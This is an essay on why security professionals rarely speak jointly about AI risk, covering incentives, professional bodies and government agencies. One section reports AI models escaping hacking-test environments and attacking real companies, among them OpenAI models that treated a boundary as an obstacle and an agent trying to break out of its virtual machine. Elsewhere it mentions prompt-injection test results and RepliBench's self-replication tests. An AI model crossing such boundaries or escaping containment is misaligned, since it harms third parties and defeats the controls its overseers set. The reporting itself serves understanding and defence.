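AI safety researchers have organised despite disagreeing about the risk. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes interviews with 17 of them. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more disagreement with this and other standard views than expected. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and gives this as a reason for more research. Many people in the field had nevertheless signed the extinction statement in 2023, as had Schneier, who didn't believe the part about extinction.

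The cryptographers of 1997 worked around their political differences by adopting a narrow charter. A group of security and AI safety experts could do the same for AI agents. They might ask, for instance, what a laboratory should have in place before it tests a model that can hack. People who fear misaligned AI and people who fear careless engineers would both want a good answer.

People can therefore act together without agreeing on what the threat is, though agreement helps. When they disagree, someone has to choose a question narrow enough for all of them to answer.

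### Misaligned AI or careless engineering

The disagreement had a real example by July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. According to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, the models combined stolen credentials with zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker.

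Days later, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had attacked three companies during tests, and then Meta disclosed a similar case. Irregular, the firm whose staff helped write the security agenda, had run the tests for both Anthropic and Meta. In both cases, the test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been.

Many security professionals saw nothing new in this. Snehal Antani, who runs the security testing company Horizon3.ai, said in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) that the AI companies' "fear-mongering" was causing a "collective eye roll" among practitioners. Ilia Kolochenko, the founder of ImmuniWeb, told TechRadar that Anthropic's disclosure looked like unimpressive marketing. He also suggested that models were cheating because poor training data was making them dumber. That is hard to believe, because the models had just found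 unknown vulnerabilities and chained them together.

A better argument for the sceptics is that people built the test environments, switched off some of the models' usual safeguards and told the models to hack things. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in those environments. If a human tester attacked the wrong company because of sloppy instructions, it would cause a scandal, but the instructions would explain the attack without any appeal to misalignment. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* cites Salvatore Stolfo, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who similarly said that the models had not gone rogue and were pursuing the goals people gave them.

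Security firms had also seen this behaviour before and dealt with it. Evan Peña of the startup Armadin told Axios about an exercise in which an agent had to find a "flag", hidden text that proves a break-in. The agent worked out that the flag might be on the computer running the exercise, so it tried to escape its virtual machine, the simulated computer it was confined to. Armadin responded by adding guardrails, context and rules of engagement.

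Focusing on the wrong risk can also leave familiar flaws unfixed. Sabin (2026) argues in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that AI agents can overwhelm the internet's defences just by carrying out familiar attacks faster. When Cobalt tested AI applications in 2024, its most common finding was SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database through an input field. It made up 19.4% of findings, compared with 11.5% for prompt injection. Customers had fixed only 21% of the serious flaws Cobalt found in these applications. A company with one spare engineer would do far more good by having them fix such flaws than by sending them to a workshop on superintelligence.

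The main reply is that an agent can look for weaknesses itself, whereas someone has to find and exploit a passive flaw. An agent that is blocked at one point may try another way in, and then move on to other systems. Fixing every known weakness would not have been enough at OpenAI, because the models got out through one that nobody knew about.

Infosecurity Magazine distinguishes between the two best-known cases by whether the models seemed to recognise the boundary they crossed. Anthropic's model acted as though the real systems it reached were part of the exercise, which a correct configuration would have prevented. OpenAI's models seem to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle to finishing the task. Ordinary carelessness is therefore a good explanation for the Anthropic case, and probably for Meta's, but only a partial one for OpenAI's.

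Stolfo's point is also weaker than it sounds. A system that pursues its assigned goal by means its developers never intended is close to what AI safety researchers have been warning about, and their argument does not depend on malice. Nathaniel Jones of Darktrace said in TechRadar that a legitimate goal does not guarantee legitimate behaviour. He wanted developers to specify which methods are unacceptable and have the surrounding systems enforce those limits, without relying on the model to respect them, a remedy that would also suit the sceptics.

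Both sides recommend much the same work for today's systems. They disagree about whether it will still be enough when models are much better at finding flaws than the people who build the test environments. Armadin's experience shows that guardrails can work on an agent whose tricks its makers have already seen, but it provides little evidence about whether they would work against tricks its makers haven't seen.

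### Worried practitioners, few statements

Surveys find security practitioners worried about AI, which suggests that disagreement about the threat is not the main cause of the silence. Cobalt commissioned a survey of 450 security practitioners, managers and executives in early 2025. The IT risk they named most often, at 72%, was attacks related to generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. Nearly half, 48%, believed that a "strategic pause" was "needed to recalibrate and reinforce defenses against genAI-driven threats". The other 52% thought they could defend themselves effectively without one. Support for a pause was slightly higher among senior leaders (50%) than among practitioners (45%).

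Nearly half of the security professionals surveyed by Cobalt (2025) wanted a pause in deploying generative AI so that defences could catch up. When Cobalt announced the results in June 2025, it said they were calling for a pause, which makes them sound like the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, who wanted AI companies to stop training more powerful models. In the survey, 68% of leaders and 75% of practitioners and managers saw generative AI primarily as a tool that helps security. Cobalt profits when companies worry about their AI applications.

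Cobalt's survey reveals little about fear of AI systems that act on their own, because respondents had no way to express it. When Cobalt asked which AI problems most concerned their company, the published list had eight items, and none was an agent exceeding its limits. Disclosure of sensitive information led at 46%, followed by poisoning or theft of data and models at 42%. This supports the idea that the security industry thinks mainly about attackers and data, although it is stronger evidence about the people who wrote the questions than about the respondents.

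*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners and experts. Asked for the top three AI threats to the country, 72% included misuse by adversaries, well ahead of everything else. Weaknesses in AI systems and people gradually ceding control to AI tied for third, at 39% each. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. Estimates varied widely, with half falling between 15% and 75%, but 87% of those who answered put the chance at 10% or more.

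They gave these answers between April 30 and July 15, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident can't explain their concern. The sample is a more serious problem, because the researchers recruited through their own networks, which probably attracted people already interested in AI risk, and only 16% of respondents listed cybersecurity as an area of expertise. The work was also supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The 33% therefore isn't a reliable estimate of what five million security workers believe, but the answers do show that the same people can rank attackers first and still take loss of control seriously.

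One respondent connected the two, arguing that "poor cybersecurity will enable many of these other risks". Someone who believes this can hold both the analyst's view of the email agent and the safety researcher's.

Disagreement over the threat probably helps explain why security professionals said so little about AI that acts against its developers' intentions, but it is a poor explanation for how little they said about other AI risks. Nearly half of Cobalt's respondents wanted a pause to strengthen defences against a threat they already recognised, and a majority of ISC2's members wanted their association to speak up more about AI. Neither group needed to agree on what "misalignment" means before publishing something. But most of them worked for employers who had their own reasons to buy AI quickly and say little about its risks.

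## Employers, incentives and the lack of one professional body

Even if every security professional agreed on how dangerous AI is and what governments should do about it, they might not issue a joint statement, because somebody would have to spend weeks organising it and some of the signatories' employers would object.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people in a large group may not act on a common interest. When everyone in the group benefits from a result, including those who did nothing to bring it about, each member does best by leaving the work to others. Better rules on AI would be such a result, since professionals who never campaigned for them would benefit as much as those who did.

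### A statement worth $50 million that nobody organises

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the rough size of the workforce. Suppose a good joint statement on AI would be worth $10 to each of 5 million cybersecurity professionals, or $50 million in total. Suppose also that organising it would take one person 500 hours of drafting, telephoning and chasing signatures. At $60 an hour, that time is worth $30,000.

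The statement is worth more than 1,600 times its cost, but its organiser would spend $30,000 to gain $10. If all 5 million people split the cost equally, each would owe 0.6 cents, which hardly anyone would refuse on principle. But collecting each share would cost far more than 0.6 cents, and anyone who didn't pay would still gain $10.

If there were also one firm that would gain $1 million, perhaps because the statement would make customers want its product, that firm could pay for everything itself and still come out $970,000 ahead.

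| Who pays | Cost to each payer | Gain to each payer | Result for each payer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One professional | $30,000 | $10 | Loses $29,990 |
| 3,000 professionals, equally | $10 | $10 | Breaks even |
| One firm | $30,000 | $1,000,000 | Gains $970,000 |

This assumes that the statement is certain to work. More generally, a purely self-interested person will organise alone if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *b* is their own gain from it and *c* is the cost. The firm should go ahead if it thinks the chance is better than 3%. A chance of 0.06% would be enough for the profession as a whole, but no member would organise the statement alone even if success were certain.

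The firm will pay only for a statement that suits it. If a different statement would be worth twice as much to the profession but nothing to the firm, nobody has a reason to organise it.

Olson thought small groups could often escape the problem, since each member gains more and notices who isn't helping. Large groups usually need what he called selective incentives, benefits that only those who take part receive. These can be social, as when a letter's organiser becomes better known or a signatory enjoys appearing on a list with famous names.

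We should therefore expect people to act first when a few of them have a lot at stake, or when organising takes little effort. The June 2026 letter met both conditions, since many signatories ran companies that used the best AI models, and one well-connected organiser could reach them in a weekend. The theory may also explain why security professionals said so little about AI systems that cause harm without an attacker. Everyone would benefit from preventing that harm, but until recently few security firms had much to sell that would protect against it.

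### Why there is no medical association for security

Olson discussed the American Medical Association, which doctors joined partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits. Once it had members, it could also lobby on their behalf. Security has no equivalent, partly because it has never become a single profession.

The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned a study of whether cybersecurity should be professionalized. The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce* (2013) lists six requirements that professionals usually have to meet: an exam, a course of study, a period of supervised practice, continuing education, a licence, and ethical rules that can end the career of someone who breaks them. Doctors must meet all six, but employers can hire security staff who meet none.

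The committee held three workshops and heard "almost every imaginable point of view". Supporters of professional status expected common standards to improve the quality of work, increase public trust in it and show newcomers how to build a career. Certificates are particularly useful to small firms, which may have nobody able to judge an applicant's knowledge.

But new requirements would keep people out of a field that already had too few. They might exclude self-taught hackers, who include some of the field's best people. By the time experts agree on what an exam should cover, attackers may have changed their methods. Once the exam exists, candidates have less reason to learn anything it leaves out.

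Licensing is also difficult because no licensed engineer could vouch for a computer system that intelligent people are trying to break. Parnas saw a similar problem in missile defence. The committee thought it was too early for broad licensing. Even software engineering, a larger and older field, had argued about licences for decades, and only Texas recognised professional software engineers.

The committee concluded that cybersecurity was "too broad and diverse" to be one profession. It found a compelling case for professional status only in digital forensics, where investigators examine computers for evidence to use in court. Even there, the National Research Council learned at a workshop that two federal organisations had opposite policies. One wanted all its experts certified so that courts would believe them, while the other discouraged certification because a lawyer could use a failed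 exam to discredit a capable witness.

This is sound advice about hiring, but the department had asked about the size and skill of the workforce, and the committee did not consider the value of having somebody to speak for that workforce. The report does mention that professions develop shared values and a common mindset, which help people work together across organisations. A field that stays open to talented outsiders has less of this shared outlook.

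Certification bodies partly make up for the lack of a single professional body. ISC2 awards the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), CompTIA has its own certificates, and by 2013 there were so many others that the department had built a searchable catalogue of them. But a certification body speaks only for its own customers, who can take their next exam elsewhere if they dislike its politics. If it withdraws someone's certificate, that person can still work. Some of the professionals who spoke at the workshops left certificates off their CVs because certain employers saw them as a bad sign.

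Britain has tried to bring these bodies together. ISC2, the Chartered Institute of Information Security, the computing society BCS and others formed an alliance to support the government's plan for recognising security professionals. The resulting UK Cyber Security Council was scheduled to launch in March 2021, according to the Engineering Council's *UK Cyber Security Council begins as independent body*. It has a royal charter, and Government Technology's *Tackling the Cyber Skills Gap* describes it as the only body chartered to award professional titles in the field. The UK Cyber Security Council also keeps a national register of title holders.

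The older organisations still control much of the admission process. Four of them assess applicants under licence, and ISC2 accepts only people who already hold one of its certificates. This probably made cooperation easier, because the Council gives its members' certificates an extra use instead of replacing them.

In April 2026, the Council opened a fourth title, Associate, for people seeking their first security job (Salivio, *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants*, 2026). The government is also creating a Cyber Profession for its own staff and will align it with the Council's standard (teiss, *The Associate Cyber Security Professional registration*, 2026).

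The Council remains very small. It approved 386 people for its register in the year to March 2025, up from 231 the year before. The total for both years is fewer than one in 200 of Britain's roughly 143,000 security workers. The Council had about 13 employees. Nobody needs its titles to practise. The British case suggests that competing bodies can agree on standards if a government pushes them, but it doesn't yet show that they can speak for the profession.

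### How independent hackers became employees

Cybersecurity once had prominent critics who worked for themselves. On May 19, 1998, seven hackers appeared before a US Senate committee under names such as Mudge, Space Rogue and Weld Pond. They belonged to the L0pht (pronounced "loft"), a group near Boston that took apart software and electronics to find flaws.

The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' transcript, *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998), is best known for Mudge's claim that any one of his group could make the internet unusable across the country within 30 minutes. CBS News' *Hackers* reported at the time that other experts thought such claims might be exaggerated.

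Their complaint about incentives has held up better. Mudge told the senators that companies sold insecure software because it was cheaper and they were not liable for the damage. Many companies had ignored the L0pht's findings until the group published them. Mudge wanted the law to hold software companies responsible when their products failed.

The L0pht was part of a larger movement. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* draws on dozens of interviews to explain how hackers persuaded the public during the 1990s that they were trustworthy experts. Hackers did this partly by publishing security flaws openly and partly through the press, where they popularised the distinction between "white hat" hackers, who stay within the law, and "black hats", who don't.

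Much of the publishing happened on Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridged version of the study, describes how staff from NASA and universities discussed flaws there with hackers they would not have met at work. As security jobs appeared, some of the hackers began using their real names so that future employers could see their work.

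Microsoft was their favourite target. In 1997, a programmer released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as a secure system. The company denied that the tool exposed a security flaw. That summer, its staff took three of its loudest critics to dinner in Las Vegas, and Mudge nearly walked out.

By 2002, Bill Gates had declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company later hired hackers to help. A L0pht member described the new policy to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". The hackers' campaign had succeeded without a professional body, but afterwards many of the people who had run it had employers to consider.

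The L0pht's members wanted salaries. They paid rent on their workshop and, as Space Rogue recalls in Decipher's *Nothing's Going to Last Forever* (2025), hoped to earn enough to "hang out all day and play". *LOpht in Transition* describes how @stake, a consultancy with $10 million in venture capital, told them they could continue their research. They voted to join in 2000. Weld Pond later wondered whether expecting to continue it had been wishful thinking, since hardly anyone paid for research at the time.

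The investors brought in a new chief executive, who fired Space Rogue. His friends did not fight the decision, and another member, Kingpin, still regrets that they didn't. "We went in as a group, and left as individuals," Kingpin told Decipher.

Moussouris, who also joined @stake, considers the change a trade-off and points out that many people have since made an honest living from hacking. That is fair, and software is probably safer as a result. But the hackers became less independent, because people who had accused software companies of ignoring their customers' safety now worked for a consultancy that had Microsoft as a client.

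### Dan Geer and the cost of monopoly

The L0pht joined @stake partly because Dan Geer might come too. Geer had managed technical development on Project Athena, MIT's campus computing system, and became @stake's chief technology officer. On September 24, 2003, he and six other well-known experts published a report on Microsoft's dominance.

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, compared the world's computers to a field planted with a single crop. When nearly everyone runs Windows, one flaw lets an attacker into nearly every machine, just as one disease can destroy the whole crop. They recommended that organisations use more varied software.

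That day, Geer told reporters that the opinions were his own and not @stake's. The next day, the company announced that his employment had ended on September 23, the day before the report came out. At first, it would not say whether he had resigned, according to Bridis (2003) in *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism*.

@stake said it had known nothing about the report until publication. In *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* (Fisher, 2003), a spokeswoman said Microsoft had "absolutely not" put pressure on the company, and Microsoft also denied any involvement. But Microsoft was a client, and *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (Computerworld, 2003) reported that it provided a hefty share of @stake's income. An unnamed @stake official told Computerworld that the dismissal was "a matter of ethics and respect for clients" and had nothing to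 do with the report's content.

Chris Wysopal, the company's research director, criticised the report's content. He accepted that variety helps security but considered the report one-sided. He told Fisher that flaws in the internet's basic protocols also affect every computer, yet nobody had ripped those out. Network Computing noted that Wysopal was the L0pht's Weld Pond. In 1998, he had sat beside Mudge as Mudge told senators that companies knowingly sold insecure software. Five years later, he was explaining why his employer disagreed with a critic of its client. He may well have believed every word, but his job meant that listeners had to wonder whether he did, a problem that even sincere employees face.

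Geer gave a different account in an interview with Fisher (2003), *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*. He said that he made similar arguments all the time and that @stake employed him to be ahead of everyone else. He thought nobody would find out whether Microsoft had played a part in his dismissal, but added that such a powerful company might not need to ask. Schneier, a co-author who also sat on @stake's advisory board, suspected the same.

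Geer later acknowledged, in an article reposted by Information Security News, that he had not really briefed @stake in advance. Most companies would be annoyed if a senior executive publicly attacked a major client without warning. The authors had also published through the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members included Microsoft's rivals Sun and Oracle. The association had supported antitrust investigations of Microsoft. The authors said it had neither paid them nor influenced the text, but its involvement made them easier to dismiss.

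If @stake acted without being asked by Microsoft, its client, the firing is a clearer example of how incentives work than a threatening call would have been, because a company that anticipates a client's anger doesn't need instructions. Other employees can likewise anticipate the risk of speaking out without being warned. *Firing Spurs Unease* (Fisher, 2003) reports that researchers expected the firing to make it harder to speak out.

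Geer had already asked nine academic experts to sign, and all nine declined. He put this down to research funding, telling Fisher that tenure gave them free speech but their funding did not necessarily do the same. At least one gave a different reason: Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University was an expert witness in a lawsuit against Microsoft and thought it unwise to sign just then, though he was appalled by the firing and wanted an outcry.

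Those who did sign had less to fear. Schneier and John Quarterman had founded their own companies, Rebecca Bace ran one, and Perry Metzger was an independent consultant, so at least four of Geer's six co-authors had no ordinary boss. The 21 chief executives who signed the June 2026 letter were in a similar position, since people at the top of a company can sign what they like as long as their customers don't object.

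Geer soon became chief scientist at another security company. A famous expert can recover from being fired, but an analyst with a mortgage and no reputation outside the office would risk more by signing the same document.

### Time, secrecy and access to models

Most practitioners are too busy to argue with their employers. The National Research Council cites a 2012 survey in which more than half of security professionals said their organisation had too few security staff. British employers were still reporting shortages in April 2026, according to Salivio. These reports deserve some caution, since the 2012 survey came from ISC2, which sells certificates and so benefits from talk of a shortage.

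Staff shortages also matter more for organising a statement than for signing one. In Olson's terms, they raise *c* for the person who would have to do the 500 hours of work. The Conficker volunteers grew exhausted from doing such work at night, but they were fighting a worm that already existed. A practitioner who proposes a statement on future AI systems has to find the time while criminals are already attacking their employer.

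Secrecy also makes joint statements harder because everyone who signs needs to see the evidence. Mudge told the senators in 1998 that L0pht members had contributed through their day jobs to a Defense Department study of attacks that could paralyse the internet. The department immediately classified the findings, although much of what they had supplied was already public.

AI security seems to have had a similar start. The former Australian intelligence official who now sells AI security training recalls that the agency treated it as a serious strategic issue in 2023, when many practitioners and academics outside it had never heard the term. The account is plausible, but it rests on one person's memory. The people who knew most couldn't publish their work, which left other researchers with little to go on.

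Private companies keep secrets too. Security consultants promise their clients confidentiality, and the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report on Fable received it through Anthropic in June 2026. Security professionals can still speak about some of what they find independently. The L0pht members testified using their own findings, because they could buy the software they wanted to test and take it apart in their workshop.

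Researchers can no longer test the best AI models freely, because the models run on the developer's computers. The developer decides who may use them, can see what users ask and can close their accounts. The 2024 letter on legal protection for researchers was an attempt to loosen this control. Researchers can test downloadable models freely, but these are some months behind, and a flaw found in one may not exist in the newest systems.

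Security companies also depend on frontier developers, which pay outside firms to test their models and choose which defenders get early access to the most powerful ones. A company that criticised these developers might lose income and tools that its competitors have. Staff at Irregular, which tested models for Anthropic and Meta, helped write a research agenda on AI security, so dependence doesn't silence everyone. But a testing firm can recommend more research and testing much more easily than it can recommend that its clients stop training larger models, which would be a stronger test of its independence.

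### Why some experts organised anyway

The cryptographers of 1997 also had to contend with employers, busy jobs and government secrets, and they still produced a report. This is a reason to doubt that incentives explain the silence on AI.

One difference is that they were arguing against a government policy that the American software industry also wanted gone, so a Microsoft employee who signed the report was helping Microsoft. On AI, speaking out usually goes against the employer's interests. A bank's CISO who calls for slower deployment may be contradicting a chief executive who has just announced that the bank will use AI everywhere.

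The Center for Democracy and Technology coordinated the work, so no author had to do all the organising, and the group was small enough for anyone's absence to be obvious. The government had published its requirements, so anyone could analyse them without permission or an account with the organisation they were criticising.

The same differences, except the one in evidence, explain the June 2026 letter fairly well. Its signatories opposed a government order, and their companies stood to benefit if it was withdrawn. Almost none of the signatories had seen the evidence.

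But employers' interests can't explain everything. In 2021, many of the same cryptographers criticised Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, which had no obvious way to punish professors who didn't depend on it. In 2024, researchers publicly asked AI companies for concessions even though they relied on those companies for access. Tenure and an independent income make it easier to speak out, but some people will do so even when they have something to lose.

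*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter, is the hardest case for Olson's theory to explain. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed a request that could slow down their own employers, though Olson would have expected most of them to keep quiet and let others take the risk. Their numbers may have protected them, since no company can easily dismiss hundreds of skilled engineers at once, whereas @stake had to dismiss only Dan Geer. They also worked close to the technology and were presumably more worried about it than the average network defender. Many security practitioners were not yet that worried by 2026, so changing their incentives would not by itself have produced a statement.

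## Government agencies as leaders

A security professional who organises a joint statement alone puts in far more than they get back, but government agencies have taxpayer-funded staff whose ordinary work includes writing drafts, calling experts and chasing replies. Agencies can also read classified evidence. Governments can force AI companies to act quickly, as the US government did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic switch off two of the world's best AI models within a day.

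Independence is harder for government agencies because politicians appoint their directors and set their budgets. Several of the most skilled agencies also break into foreign computers, so researchers who report a flaw to them can't be sure whether they will help fix it or exploit it.

### How NIST leads without giving orders

NIST is part of the Commerce Department and has no power over private companies. It develops standards through open calls, drafts and public comments, as it did with its guidance on AI. Companies are free to ignore these standards, but many adopt them because federal agencies must follow NIST's cryptography standards and few suppliers want to maintain separate products for the government and other customers.

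The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) probably did its best work as a convenor in the post-quantum cryptography competition. Most encryption on the internet depends on one of two kinds of public-key cryptography. RSA is safe as long as nobody can quickly split a very large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different mathematical problem. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one yet, but spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once somebody does. Post-quantum cryptography uses mathematics that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

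The competition took almost eight years:

1. In December 2016, NIST published its call for proposals, along with the criteria by which it would judge them.
2. By the deadline in November 2017, teams from dozens of countries had sent in 82 proposals. NIST accepted 69 as complete and published them, with code, so that anyone could attack them. Researchers broke several within weeks.
3. NIST kept 26 candidates in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020, and published its reasons each time.
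4. In February 2022, Ward Beullens of IBM's Zurich laboratory showed how to break the smallest version of Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop.
5. In July 2022, NIST chose four winners and kept four other designs for further study. Before the month was out, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium had broken SIKE, a design from the further-study group, in about an hour on a single processor core.
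6. In August 2024, NIST published the first three standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

Rainbow and SIKE had both survived years of scrutiny before researchers broke them in 2022, and it was much better to find the flaws then than after banks had installed them. NIST didn't have to pay for most of the attacks, because anyone who broke a candidate got a publication and some fame. Olson called such rewards selective incentives. NIST also didn't need anyone to sign anything, because a cryptographer who doubted a result could run the attack to check it.

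NIST had a reason to be so open. In 2006, it had standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the encrypted traffic. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the generator's two fixed constants could have kept a secret number linking them, and used it to predict all later output from a short stretch. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted such a back door, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. A panel of outside experts, including Ronald Rivest, advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

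Some suspicion remained after the competition. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had helped design several of the candidates, sued NIST in 2022 for records of the NSA's involvement. But most of the profession accepted the outcome, and no agency has yet won comparable agreement on AI.

The competition was possible because a cryptographic design stays the same through eight years of attacks and because anyone could attack one without permission, as Castryck and Decru did with SIKE. AI security lacks both conditions, since developers replace frontier models within months and outsiders can test the best ones only on the developers' terms.

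### What NIST does on AI security

NIST, which is still reviewing public comments on its Cyber AI Profile, also maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The March 2025 edition sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. An attacker who can only send inputs to a model may craft one that it misclassifies, which NIST calls evasion. An attacker who can add to the training data can poison it. Attackers may also extract private records from the training data by querying the model repeatedly. NIST lists defences too, and acknowledges that many of them have serious limits. Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the taxonomy, was one of the few people from a security company who worked on the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

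NIST's control overlays are more practical. NIST already had a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls for ordinary computer systems, from password rules to backups. An overlay picks out the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using predictive AI, running one AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. It also opened a Slack channel where anyone could comment. For the accounts agent that resets the finance director's password to approve invoices, an overlay for agents would direct the company to the controls on least privilege, which give each user only the access its job requires.

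In July 2026, NIST also launched a platform that grades AI models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This helps because a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training.

This work is useful, and practitioners can apply much of it without waiting for a law, but most of it assumes an attacker. The people at NIST best placed to study models that misbehave without being attacked are in its small AI centre.

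### The AI centre in late 2026

The US AI Safety Institute opened in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests frontier models for abilities relevant to national security, such as hacking, mostly by voluntary agreement with their developers.

For a while, the centre published its findings. In September 2025, it reported that AI agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. The result suited an administration eager to promote American AI, but the centre described its methods, so sceptics could check them. In June 2026, the centre was influential enough to join the NSA in rejecting Anthropic's first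 repairs to Fable 5.

CAISI has had less success in keeping a director. The first one appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, relayed an official's explanation that Fall's appointment had been interim from the start, and reported that the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks.

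In November there was still no successor. By then the centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, officials had recently asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. The claim comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could change or soften its findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

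The agency's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase it, which is sensible, though a little awkward for an agency that is supposed to test OpenAI's models.

The centre's failure to publish its tests harms it more as a convenor than the lack of a permanent director. Outside experts can work with a temporary director, but they can't endorse, correct or build on unpublished tests.

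### CISA and the White House task force

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US government agency that most practitioners deal with. It warns companies about vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and helps operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals protect themselves. Because it doesn't conduct espionage or hack into computers, it should be a natural leader on AI-enabled attacks.

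CISA is in poor shape. Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent* reports that the agency lost a third of its workforce after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that he has proposed cutting its budget by more than $250 million. He turned against CISA when its officials refused to support his claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The agency got full access to Anthropic's Mythos model only in early June 2026, about two months after the first companies did. It had also left passwords for its own systems on a public website, possibly for six months.

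On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI's security risks while keeping American companies competitive. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the group would coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, civil society groups and critical infrastructure. Dealing with critical infrastructure is CISA's main job, yet CISA had no visible role, and a month later it was still missing from public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts warned that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

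Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He has called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential", and the White House presents the task force as a way to keep the country's lead in AI. Neither statement explains why the agency with the best contacts among operators should stay outside the task force.

CISA has been only partly excluded. In September it joined the NSA and the FBI in warning about Chinese companies copying American models, and in December it joined the NSA and the White House's cyber office in a statement on cryptography. An agency can also do useful work without being on a task force. But operators may hesitate to report their own failures if they see intelligence officials in charge, because they don't know who else will read the reports.

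The same problem affects plans for an AI information-sharing centre, where competing companies could tell each other in confidence about attacks. American banks have had their own information-sharing centre since 1999, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI under the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. Such a centre depends on personal trust, and CISA keeps losing the people who had earned it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped run CISA's tracking of software flaws, was leaving.

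### Britain's two bodies

In Britain, by contrast, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises companies and the public on computer security, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In November 2023, the NCSC and CISA published guidelines on building AI systems securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and daily operation.

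The NCSC's staff can also be usefully blunt about technical limits. In December 2025, they warned developers not to treat prompt injection like SQL injection, an old database flaw. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. The NCSC therefore doubted that anyone could fully prevent prompt injection, and advised companies to limit the damage a successful attack could do.

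The AI Security Institute covers the remaining risk better than any American agency. Its staff study attackers who use AI and also whether humans could lose control of models. In 2025, for example, they built RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as buying server time or obtaining its own files. The institute publishes much of its work and gives away its testing software, so researchers elsewhere can repeat the tests.

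The UK AI Security Institute relies on agreements with developers for access to their models, because British law does not require them to provide it. The institute also takes money from some developers for joint projects. Anthropic and Amazon were among the backers of the £15 million alignment research fund it launched in July 2025. This is a small part of its spending, and the institute depends far more on ministers, who changed its name and priorities that year.

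The institute has knowledge of AI models that security agencies often lack, and the NCSC has contacts with thousands of companies. Together they come closer than any single agency to covering all three kinds of AI risk. But neither could easily speak for a worldwide profession, and American developers have more reason to fear the US government than the British one.

### The Five Eyes statement of June 22, 2026

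The most prominent official warning about AI came from British and American security agencies, including CISA, and their allies. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), six officials told the leaders of companies and other organisations that frontier models would soon exceed industry's expectations: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

| Signatory | Body | Parent organisation |
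| --- | --- | --- |
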